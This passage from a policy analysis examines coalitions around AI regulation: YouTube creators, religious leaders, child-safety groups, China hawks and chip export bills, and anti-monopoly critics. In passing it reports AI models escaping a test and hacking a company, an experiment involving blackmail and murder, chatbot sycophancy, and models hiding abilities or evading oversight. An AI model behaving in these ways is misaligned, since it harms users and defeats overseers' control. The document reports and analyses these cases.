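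### Team Human and the online creators

Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign page from the fall of 2026, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements," backed by AI chip tracking and an international watchdog. Its demands do not include copyright. Its signers are mostly YouTubers, including Mark Rober, with 83 million subscribers, and the science channel Kurzgesagt, with nearly 26 million. The Center for AI Safety planned to deliver the public's signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

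The page mentions artists who compete with copies of themselves, but the campaign asks only for a slowdown, so a license could not meet its demand. The campaign is close to the coalition that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, with many members and one demand. The creators joined for different reasons. The maker of Joseph's Machines cites AI models that escaped a test and hacked a company in July, while Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment and Jenny Hoyos to fight misinformation.

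The campaign claims a combined audience of more than 300 million subscribers. That figure is weak evidence of how many people agree with the campaign, since someone can watch Rober for the engineering without endorsing a treaty. The signers also earn much of their living on YouTube, which belongs to Google, one of the companies they want to slow down.

AI safety groups had already learned that creators could help them reach many more people. All the videos on the British nonprofit ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science program, that drew 1.8 million views. Green took the arguments seriously but said he leaned toward thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us." Paying for videos makes it easier for opponents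 to call public concern artificial, as Leicht warned, even when creators disclose the payment and keep their own opinions.

Competition for viewers can also distort the message. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, had little success with one about an Anthropic experiment until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder." It then reached 10 million views. Spartz had found the murder detail in Anthropic's paper, but creators whose income depends on views have a strong incentive to lead with whatever is most frightening. The groups that promote them will share the blame if viewers later feel misled.

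## Religious bodies and child-safety groups

Opponents can dismiss a sponsored video as paid publicity more easily than an appeal from a pope or a bereaved mother. Religious bodies and child-safety groups also reach conservatives who may distrust unions and Hollywood. Pastors speak every week to congregations that already accept their authority on moral questions. In *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom*, Chris MacKenzie of the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation credits outspoken faith leaders with helping the group's mission.

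### What religious critics object to

Religious critics usually begin with what a human being is. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from two Vatican departments, starts from the Book of Genesis, in which God creates humans in his own image and calls them to "till" and "keep" the earth. Christian tradition counts intelligence as an essential part of that likeness. According to the Italian news agency 9colonne, *Antiqua et Nova* concludes that people should not regard AI as a person or deify it, and should use it only to complement human intelligence.

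The warning against deifying AI is about idolatry, the worship of something people have made. Pope Francis raised a related fear in January 2024, when he said that people could misuse thinking machines out of a "temptation to become like God without God." The Reverend Johnnie Moore, president of the Congress of Christian Leaders, an American evangelical group, told AFP that it was perilous for individuals to assume godlike powers and make decisions for everyone else (Business Report, 2025).

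Work and the family come up just as often. Moore and other evangelicals have written that nearly all religious traditions warn against a world where work is no longer necessary. Francis's successor, Leo XIV, told Catholic legislators in August 2026 that AI threatens the family and that algorithms are creating a new form of domination (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*).

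These beliefs can make religious groups oppose superintelligence more firmly than AI safety advocates do. Many advocates would accept superintelligence if scientists proved that humans could control it. Someone who considers it an idol, or who thinks people need work to live well, would still object. The same person might have little interest in testing whether models can help people make biological weapons, since a model can pass that test and still replace workers or pose as a child's friend.

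Some religious conservatives may also distrust the AI safety movement. In a statement published by Hardin, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person." AI ethics advocates made a similar charge against the safety movement in 2023. Some safety advocates hope that advanced AI will one day transform human life, so they and Toscano want very different futures, even if they can oppose the same companies for now.

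### Pope Leo and the Vatican

Pope Leo called AI one of the biggest challenges facing humanity within days of his election in May 2025. A year later he made it the subject of his first encyclical, a formal letter on church teaching, titled *Magnifica Humanitas*. In it, he called for robust regulation and a slowdown of the technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) compares the encyclical to what Francis did for climate change. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, notes that Leo talked about a pause long before AI company leaders took up the idea in September 2026.

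Pope Leo addressed loss of control most directly on a flight home from France in September 2026, when a reporter asked what the United States and China should do to keep AI from causing a catastrophe. President Trump had called worries about AI going rogue a "hoax." Winfield reports in *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’* that Leo said the worries were not "fake news" and that people should take the experts' concerns seriously. He added that he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night. He wanted political leaders, AI companies and social organizations to meet and consider what might be coming.

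The remark's tone may be as useful to AI safety advocates as its content. When a religious leader calmly treats loss of control as a serious possibility, it is harder to portray the fear as a fixation of a few people in San Francisco. But reporters presented the remark as a rebuke to Trump, which may make it less persuasive to his supporters.

The Vatican also talks to AI companies directly. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), from the American bishops' conference, describes nearly ten years of conversations, known as the Minerva Dialogues, between church leaders and executives from firms such as Google and LinkedIn. When Leo presented his encyclical, Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah spoke at the event. These contacts let the church raise its concerns with people who build the technology. Appearing beside a pope who wants AI regulated could make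 Anthropic look more responsible than its competitors, whether or not it changes anything.

### Evangelicals and the interfaith letter

Evangelical leaders had raised concerns about losing control of AI a year before the encyclical. In May 2025, Moore and the Reverend Samuel Rodriguez, president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, led an open letter to Trump. They supported rapid development of AI tools that cure diseases but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control," according to Time's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. Many AI safety advocates hold a similar position. The Future of Life Institute hosts the text, *Christianity in the Age of AI*, on its website.

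The signers made the request in terms Trump might like. They called him "the AI President" and wrote that he led the world "by Divine Providence," according to 860 AM The Answer, a radio station. They asked him to have a new advisory council or an existing body consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. Fox News counted 18 pastors and faith leaders among the signers, including the head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination. Trump already knew Moore, who had served on his evangelical board during his first campaign, and Rodriguez, who had spoken at his first inauguration.

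That access has had little visible effect on Trump's policy. Sixteen months later he was still calling the danger a hoax, and his administration preferred light regulation. The letter may have done more to show other conservatives that they could worry about AI without joining the left. The letter isn't a measure of how many churchgoers agree, since a denomination's leader can sign without asking its members.

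The National Association of Evangelicals, which represents many denominations and churches, has concentrated on more immediate harms. It joined a coalition that urged the House of Representatives to rein in chatbots. Its president, Walter Kim, later endorsed the declaration that the Future of Life Institute announced in March 2026, as did Moore. Curi listed Kim and San Francisco's Catholic archbishop, Salvatore Cordileone, as speakers at the institute's assembly that September.

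In November 2025, 43 faith leaders wrote to Congress to oppose using the annual defense bill to preempt state AI laws. The copy published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) lists rabbis from several congregations and David Zvi Kalman, a scholar at the Shalom Hartman Institute, a Jewish research center. Other signers included an editor of a journal of Latter-day Saint thought and an officer of Liberty Counsel Action, a conservative Christian group. As in other blocking coalitions, members didn't have to agree on superintelligence to take part.

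### Why lawmakers act on child safety

Supporters of child-safety laws can point to specific victims, whose parents can testify, whereas a legislator who votes for a law against loss of control can't point to anyone it would have saved. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, now advocates for federal laws on AI and social media. California named its 2026 chatbot law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT.

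The issue also crosses party lines. The California Senate passed that bill, SB 1119, by 39 votes to 0. Attorneys general from 42 states wrote to several large developers about chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions. In a March 2026 poll reported by The Daily Signal, 77% of voters preferred a candidate who would protect minors over one who wanted no restrictions on AI. That result is weak evidence of how voters would choose between two kinds of regulation, because few people want no regulation.

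Sympathy for victims doesn't guarantee a strong law. In October 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a California bill that would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots, which are designed for sustained social interaction, if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, responded in her office's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). She named Raine, cited more than 150 other children lost to social media and AI, and blamed the technology industry's lobbying.

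### Conservative family groups and Florida

The Alliance for a Better Future, which plans to spend at least $10 million, brought conservative family groups into this fight. It launched in March 2026, days after the White House released an AI framework that many child-safety advocates found too weak. Its members include the Family Policy Alliance, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the American Principles Project. Axios also listed the Heritage Foundation, but The Daily Signal has since corrected its own story to say that Heritage is not a member.

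The alliance's program is mostly about protecting children and stopping technology companies from eliminating state laws. Its launch video includes parents' testimony to Congress, along with a question that could have come from an AI safety group, whether people will control AI or AI will control them. The Daily Signal reports that the Trump administration tried to kill child-safety bills in Utah and Florida, both Republican states, which gives the alliance's members reason to resist the White House on these issues.

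On March 9, 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group, announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on a training curriculum for crisis counselors and a statewide form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. The form is a small version of the incident reporting that advocates want for frontier models. The project gives the institute experience with a state government and a Republican governor as a partner, but officials wouldn't learn from the form about a dangerous model that a company is testing internally.

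### The fight over OpenAI's ballot initiative

Child-safety groups disagreed sharply in 2026 over whether to work with OpenAI. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had sponsored the bill AB 1064, and in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* it blamed the technology lobby for the bill's veto. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then planned separate ballot initiatives in California. OpenAI's largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems, according to CalMatters (2026).

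On January 9, 2026, they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the new measure, which would require companies to estimate users' ages, stop chatbots from fostering emotional dependency and submit to independent safety audits. Jim Steyer, the group's chief executive, described the deal as strategy and said he would use any political tool to get most of what he wanted.

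Other advocates thought Steyer had given away too much and had left them out. Two groups that had sponsored California technology laws, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and Tech Oversight California, circulated a letter to lawmakers objecting that the measure protected children only from "severe harms," which it defined to exclude emotional distress. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* explains another concern, that if voters approved the measure, the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to change it, which could lock in weak rules while the technology kept changing.

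Common Sense met with its critics in February, and the campaign paused. In a March letter, a wider group of child-safety, civil society and technology policy organizations asked OpenAI to withdraw the initiative. EPIC, which signed the letter, said the measure would have limited families' ability to sue and let a company accused of harming children write its own rules.

OpenAI's funding of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition caused a separate dispute. A January state filing, OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), lists the company as a sponsor. Yet some people involved in the coalition were surprised to learn who was paying for it, and one nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling," according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. At least two groups left, Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition* reports. The policies themselves were fairly uncontroversial,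 so the coalition seems to have lost members it might have kept if it hadn't hidden its sponsor.

Common Sense and OpenAI dropped the initiative, and the legislature took over its framework. By July, SB 1119 required annual independent audits, risk assessments and a public system for reporting incidents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Children who suffered actual harm, or parents acting for them, could sue for damages. Encode supported the bill but wanted it to be stronger. The California Chamber of Commerce led a group of trade associations that opposed it unless legislators reduced the compliance burden.

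OpenAI endorsed SB 1119 shortly before it passed. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the bill built on OpenAI's earlier work, including the initiative. Newsom signed it on September 10 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

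Both sides of the split can claim some credit. The initiative gave legislators a framework and committed OpenAI to audits. The critics kept the rules out of the ballot process, and the July bill gave families a right to sue. But OpenAI's support fits Yandle's account of bootleggers, who back a rule because it hurts their competitors. The company had launched a teenage version of ChatGPT in August, before the bill passed, and an association of startups complained that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on smaller companies.

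### Whether a children's law takes the place of a frontier law

AI safety advocates fear that a popular children's law could leave politicians feeling they have dealt with AI. The July version of SB 1119, for example, covered companion chatbots and required companies to assess risks to children, but it excluded employers who offer a chatbot only to their own staff. An AI company could therefore comply while using a more dangerous model internally to write code or conduct AI research, where many advocates expect a loss of control to begin.

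Companies can also support one kind of law while weakening the other. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reports that OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm and would stop applying if Congress passed overlapping legislation. A company benefits from accepting lawsuits over chatbots in exchange for protection from lawsuits over disasters, because the disaster claims could be far larger.

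California's record doesn't show that one AI law simply substitutes for another. In the fall of 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, the law on catastrophic risk, and vetoed AB 1064, the stricter children's bill. He also signed SB 243, a milder law on chatbots and suicide. The strength of each bill and the industry's opposition seem to have mattered more than whether the governor had already signed another AI law. Voters' concern about AI may also extend beyond children. In a poll on the principles in the March declaration, 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and 77% agreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment. People can agree with a principle without caring much about it, but the result suggests that many would accept further rules.

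Supporters of starting with children argue that the law builds oversight that officials can extend later. Under the July version of SB 1119, California's attorney general would have to write rules for AI audits and publish a yearly report, and researchers could study anonymized audit data. Auditors would gain experience with AI companies, and judges and juries would get used to the idea that a chatbot's maker can be liable for its harmful answers. Some of this would carry over to frontier models, though an auditor who can check parental controls may not know how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities.

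One part of the children's law is closer to the technical problem that worries AI safety advocates. The July bill would have required companies to prevent excessive sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The committee's analysis traces sycophancy to training on human feedback, which can reward a model for agreeing with users rather than telling them the truth. It cites Stanford researchers who found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than people did. Sycophancy is a mild form of misalignment, because developers meant to train a model to be helpful and it learned to flatter instead. A company that has to measure and reduce sycophancy for children would at least get practice at correcting a goal it didn't intend to train.

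Whether that practice leads to stronger laws depends partly on what parents will accept in a federal deal. Lawmakers have already tried to make preemption more acceptable by exempting child-safety laws, as in the compromise version of the 2025 moratorium. But Garcia told Curi that parents of social media victims would not trade "a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act for a bad AI law." Parents have campaigned for years for the act, a federal bill meant to protect children online.

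Garcia did not define a bad AI law. If she means one that shields companies from lawsuits, parents could become strong allies against limits on liability for catastrophes. If she means only one that fails children, a federal law could satisfy parents and still override SB 53. AI safety advocates would need to agree with parents' groups on what counts as a bad law before Congress offers a deal.

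## The national security community

Security officials can find out whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and they can stop a shipment of chips to China. Parents can persuade a legislature to regulate chatbots, but they can't do either of these things. Republicans who ignore AI safety advocates also listen to security officials and to China hawks, who favor a hard line against Beijing. But many officials and hawks want the United States to build the most powerful AI before China does, and safety advocates fear that such a race could end in catastrophe.

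### What security officials bring

AI safety advocates need the government most for testing. To test whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon, an examiner has to know which steps are hard, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. Officials with security clearances can use it in a test. The Pentagon also has far more money than any safety group. Its July 2025 contract with Anthropic alone was worth $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

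Under laws on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, government officials can already refuse to license a sale of AI chips without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, counts four comprehensive laws of this kind since 1949.

When hawks do want a new law, they can attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The 2025 version ran to more than 3,000 pages (WilmerHale, *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, 2025). Few members dare to oppose the bill, so a measure that might never get 60 Senate votes alone can pass as a small part of it.

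### Where the two groups agree

AI safety advocates and the national security community both want to keep terrorists and hostile states from using AI to make biological weapons or break into computers. Both also want companies to guard their models' weights, the trained parameters that make a model work. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. President Biden's export rule of January 2025 covered weights as well as chips, according to Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025).

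Some safety groups have adopted the hawks' vocabulary. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, built a policy proposal on "Nonproliferation, Deterrence, and Competitiveness." The terms come from *Superintelligence Strategy*, which the center's founder, Dan Hendrycks, wrote with former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. As nonproliferation measures, the group wants export controls and technology that verifies where advanced chips are.

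The goal of beating other countries at AI is hard to reconcile with the fear of losing control of it. If a superintelligent system escapes human control, it makes little difference which country built it. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued for a chip bill by saying "we are in an AI arms race." The bill would also require the administration to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy." An AI safety advocate and a hawk can both support the bill while disagreeing about whether any country should try to win that race.

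### How AI becomes a security issue

In the 1990s, the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how a subject becomes a security issue. Someone with authority declares that something valuable, usually the state, faces a threat to its existence. They call this a securitizing move, and it succeeds only if an audience that matters, such as a legislature or the public, accepts it. Leaders can then take measures that people would not normally tolerate, such as secrecy, emergency powers or bans without much debate. Questions about cost, fairness and who benefits get less attention. The theory does not address whether the threat is real, but its founders generally saw securitization as a failure of ordinary politics.

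*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) applies securitization theory to advanced AI and points out that security agencies have an advantage in securitizing an issue because they can classify information and decide who takes part. AI safety advocates make securitizing moves too. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) counts warnings about existential risk among them. The advocates and the hawks are therefore asking governments to treat different threats as the emergency.

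| Step | AI safety advocates | China hawks |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares the threat | Scientists, some company leaders | Members of Congress, former security officials |
| What is in danger | Humanity | The United States and its lead in technology |
| Where the danger comes from | AI that nobody can control | China equipped with American chips |
| How the audience has responded | Much of the public worries, but the White House is unconvinced | Large majorities in Congress agree |
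| Exceptional measures | Limits on training, international inspection | Export bans, chip tracking, classified programs |
| What drops out of debate | The benefits of faster progress | Whether anyone should build superintelligence |

National security hawks' concerns about AI can absorb those of safety advocates. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that this had happened in Washington by October 2022, when the US imposed the first sweeping export controls after concern had shifted from misuse of advanced AI in general to China in particular.

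### The joint campaign for chip export controls

Developers need huge numbers of specialized chips to train advanced AI, and American companies design most of the best ones, many of them by Nvidia. As late as March 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China access to leading American AI hardware, according to Phenomenal World (2025). The Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, then allowed them again a few months later. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips because China would otherwise build its own.

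AI safety advocates and hawks responded with the GAIN AI Act, a bill requiring chipmakers to fill American orders before selling to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. In September 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and American Compass, a conservative economic policy group, wrote to Senate leaders urging them to keep the act in the defense bill. They called it "America First" and described computing power as "jet fuel" for American companies, but did not mention catastrophic risk. Former security officials later joined them in a second letter (MacKenzie, *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*).

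This was an odd bill for people who fear superintelligence, because it would have given more chips to the American companies most likely to build superintelligence. Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill. AI safety advocates could argue that a larger American lead would leave time for safety work, but the letter did not include that argument.

Opponents raised the subject of catastrophe even when advocates avoided it. Nvidia had already dismissed Biden's rule as "doomer science fiction," according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. It now portrayed a Republican senator's bill as left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers," which shocked the bill's Republican supporters, according to *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*. Other objections were more serious. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* quotes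 Microsoft's finance chief as saying the company had been short of space or power rather than chips.

In October 2025, the Senate voted 77 to 20 to pass a defense bill that included the GAIN AI Act, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Congressional negotiators removed the act in December after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House. TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* describes the fight as setting "China hawks and AI safety advocates" against Nvidia and other companies.

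That month, the administration also announced it would allow sales of the much stronger H200. Its January 2026 rule limited shipments of each such chip to half of that chip's American sales. Khawam reports that China could still have bought the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice what its own factories were expected to produce in 2026. But the rule also made exporters certify that there was enough supply in the United States (Mayer Brown, 2026), a weaker version of what the GAIN AI Act would have required.

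### How the chip bills came back

In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). The bill would let officials restrict foreign customers' use of American chips over the internet. Nine days later, Mast's House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2. Before that vote, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued to Republicans in a fact sheet that the bill would strengthen Trump's AI plan, as Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reports. The hawkish group FDD Action also asked the committee to approve the bill, in *Support AI Overwatch Act, Other Key National Security Bills at HFAC Markup* (2026).

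The January version of the AI OVERWATCH Act banned exports of the most powerful chips to China and other adversaries. For chips like the H200, officials would have to give Congress 30 days' notice, and Congress could pass a resolution to block the sale. The president could veto that resolution, so blocking a sale would usually require a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Khawam notes that members have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales under a similar law, and none has stopped a sale. The notice requirement would make deals public, but only the ban would reliably keep chips out of China.

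By July, the AI OVERWATCH Act and two related bills were headed into the Senate's defense bill, which was about as far as the GAIN AI Act had got. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson on a "developing consensus" in Congress for limiting exports.

On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval that supporters needed to attach three chip export bills to the final defense bill. The bills would ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. They would also require tracking of advanced chips sent abroad and restrict sales of the machines that make them, according to Faisal. Congress had not yet voted on the final text. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser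 of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

The scandal probably helped more than any argument about AI. But Congress could act quickly because supporters, with help from AI safety advocates, had already written the bills and gathered votes from both parties.

The bills would do less to prevent loss of control. Suppose they extended America's lead over China from nine months to fifteen, to use invented numbers. American companies could spend the extra six months on safety research, but the bills would not stop them from building stronger models instead. Chip tracking may be more useful. Customs officials want it to catch smugglers, but inspectors would need something like it to verify compliance with a treaty on AI development, which is why the Team Human campaign asks for it too.

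### The renamed institutes

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The new center would still test models for national security risks and would also study foreign models.

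In both countries, "safety" had become associated with concerns about bias that the governments wanted to drop, so AI ethics advocates lost more from the name changes than AI safety advocates did. The British institute kept working on loss of control, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. The American center gives loss of control less attention. This difference suggests that an institute's instructions matter more than its name, though a government that wants to test only for weapons can justify that more easily at an institute for "security."

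### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic has been among the most hawkish AI companies on China. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared chip exports to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." This stance did not protect the company when it tried to limit how the US military could use its Claude models.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted military use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. The Pentagon relied on two legal grounds, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

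In August 2026, a federal judge in California struck down one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems a national security risk. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

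The Pentagon's side reasonably argues that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how to defend the country. But AI safety advocates who want officials to treat AI as a weapon should expect those officials to want to use it that way. In this case, the government used a security power against a company that asked that a person stay in control of lethal force, a limit that religious bodies, unions and many AI safety advocates support.

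### The weaker response to AI's own break-ins

Washington has reacted less forcefully to dangers from American AI systems. Anthropic's Mythos model had shown strong hacking abilities by the summer of 2026, and in July AI models escaped a test and hacked a company. Yet President Trump's executive order on AI did not require testing before release, and in September he was still calling worries about rogue AI a hoax. Meanwhile, Congress was preparing to ban chip sales to China.

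One explanation comes from securitization theory, which holds that audiences are easier to persuade of a threat when a foreign enemy is behind it. The July incident involved no foreign enemy. An official who fears Chinese hackers can also conclude that the United States needs a better hacking model of its own. Incidents like these help AI safety advocates only if the advocates can persuade officials that the AI system itself may be the intruder.

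### Whether the security argument is worth its risks

Supporters of working with the security community can point out that the House gave remote access controls 369 votes, and that no federal bill on catastrophic risk has come close. Governments also rarely accept large economic costs to prevent something that has never happened, except when they believe the country's survival is at stake. A worldwide limit on superintelligence would need inspectors, intelligence agencies and perhaps sanctions, which only security officials can provide.

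The most serious objection is that talk of a race can speed up the race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a model in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In the same model, safety investment can increase the risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Export controls could reduce the danger by keeping China further behind. But the Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) argues that each new control strengthens China's commitment to building its own chip industry, which would eventually close the gap and leave Washington with less influence over Chinese AI.

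The evidence on that point is mixed. Chinese officials have made self-sufficiency a goal whether or not they can buy American chips, and Beijing has at times told companies not to buy them. For now, the chip shortage seems to be holding Chinese companies back. Khawam cites a leading Alibaba scientist who put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years at 20% at most, mainly because of limited computing power.

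Secrecy could harm the rest of the coalition. If officials learn from a classified test that a model tries to escape oversight, independent auditors, unions and voters may never hear of it. Nobody outside the government could then check whether officials responded. AI safety advocates with security clearances might know more but be unable to warn the public.

Safety advocates have lost little support among leading Democrats so far by allying with hawks. Senator Elizabeth Warren backs all three chip bills, and in September she joined other Senate Democrats in pressing Trump over his dealings with Chinese leader Xi Jinping, as Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports. The left would find surveillance and autonomous weapons much harder to accept. The teachers' union opposes unrestricted military use of AI, and many AI ethics advocates have spent their careers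 opposing the surveillance that security agencies want.

China has objected to the chip bills. In July, its embassy told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Trump and Xi still met in September. Americans for Responsible Innovation has tried to support both controls and negotiation. In *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, it celebrated a vote against chip smuggling. It also welcomed reports of planned US–China talks on AI safety and published a poll in which Republicans wanted Trump to negotiate with China on AI.

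Rivals have made security agreements before. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union banned a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors count missiles and watch factories, so neither had to trust the other's intentions. AI models are much easier to hide than missiles, but the data centers that train the largest models are not, and governments could count the chips inside them. Hawks who want to track chips to keep them from China could therefore help build the tools to verify a deal with China. They would still have to accept limits on how American companies develop AI, which the chip bills do not include.

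## Anti-monopoly, civil liberties and open-source groups

China hawks trust the government to track chips and to test AI models in secret. Anti-monopoly groups, civil liberties groups and open-source developers trust both officials and companies much less. They fear that AI will leave power in a few hands. Many AI safety advocates share that fear, since whoever controlled a superintelligent system might be able to overrule everyone else.

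Safety rules can make this problem worse. If developers need a license, a large company can hire lawyers and testers to get one, while a start-up may give up. Many proposals spare small developers for now by covering only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but whoever sets that threshold also influences who can compete. Secret testing gives more power to officials and to the companies they test.

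### The People's AI Action Plan

In July 2025, just before the Trump administration released its own AI plan, more than 90 organizations launched the People's AI Action Plan. The AI Now Institute published a member list that includes anti-monopoly groups such as the Open Markets Institute, consumer and privacy groups such as Public Citizen and EPIC, and many unions and environmental organizations. Civic Tech Guide's *People's AI Action Plan* (2025) later put the number at more than 130.

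The founding statement calls for AI policy that serves the public rather than technology billionaires, but leaves the specifics to each member. A teachers' union and a clean-air group could therefore sign the same text without agreeing on what Congress should enact. None of the listed members works mainly on catastrophic risk. The closest link to that work is Economic Security California, whose sister organization had cosponsored SB 1047.

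AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests keeping the developers of large models out of related markets and barring chip designers from investing in AI developers. The investment ban could appeal to safety advocates because it would cut off one source of money for training larger models. Advocates who want fewer companies in the AI race would find it harder to support breaking up a large developer.

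### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests. Large companies can do this by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, as in Yandle's story of the bootleggers, or by keeping the rules that apply to themselves weak.

On the left, AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that concern about existential risk brought governments closer to the AI industry. Most of the resulting measures were voluntary, and companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI worked with the government institutes that test models. AI Now also criticizes SB 813, a 2025 California bill that would have let companies certify their own models as safe and use the certificate for protection against lawsuits. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*,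 Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying AI needs no regulation, but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

On the right, the best-known critic is Trump's adviser David Sacks. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which set off new calls for regulation in September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wants product liability, not an approval system, to discipline AI companies. Critics on the left and right therefore suspect the same companies, but AI Now wants stricter rules that the industry doesn't write, while Sacks wants fewer rules.

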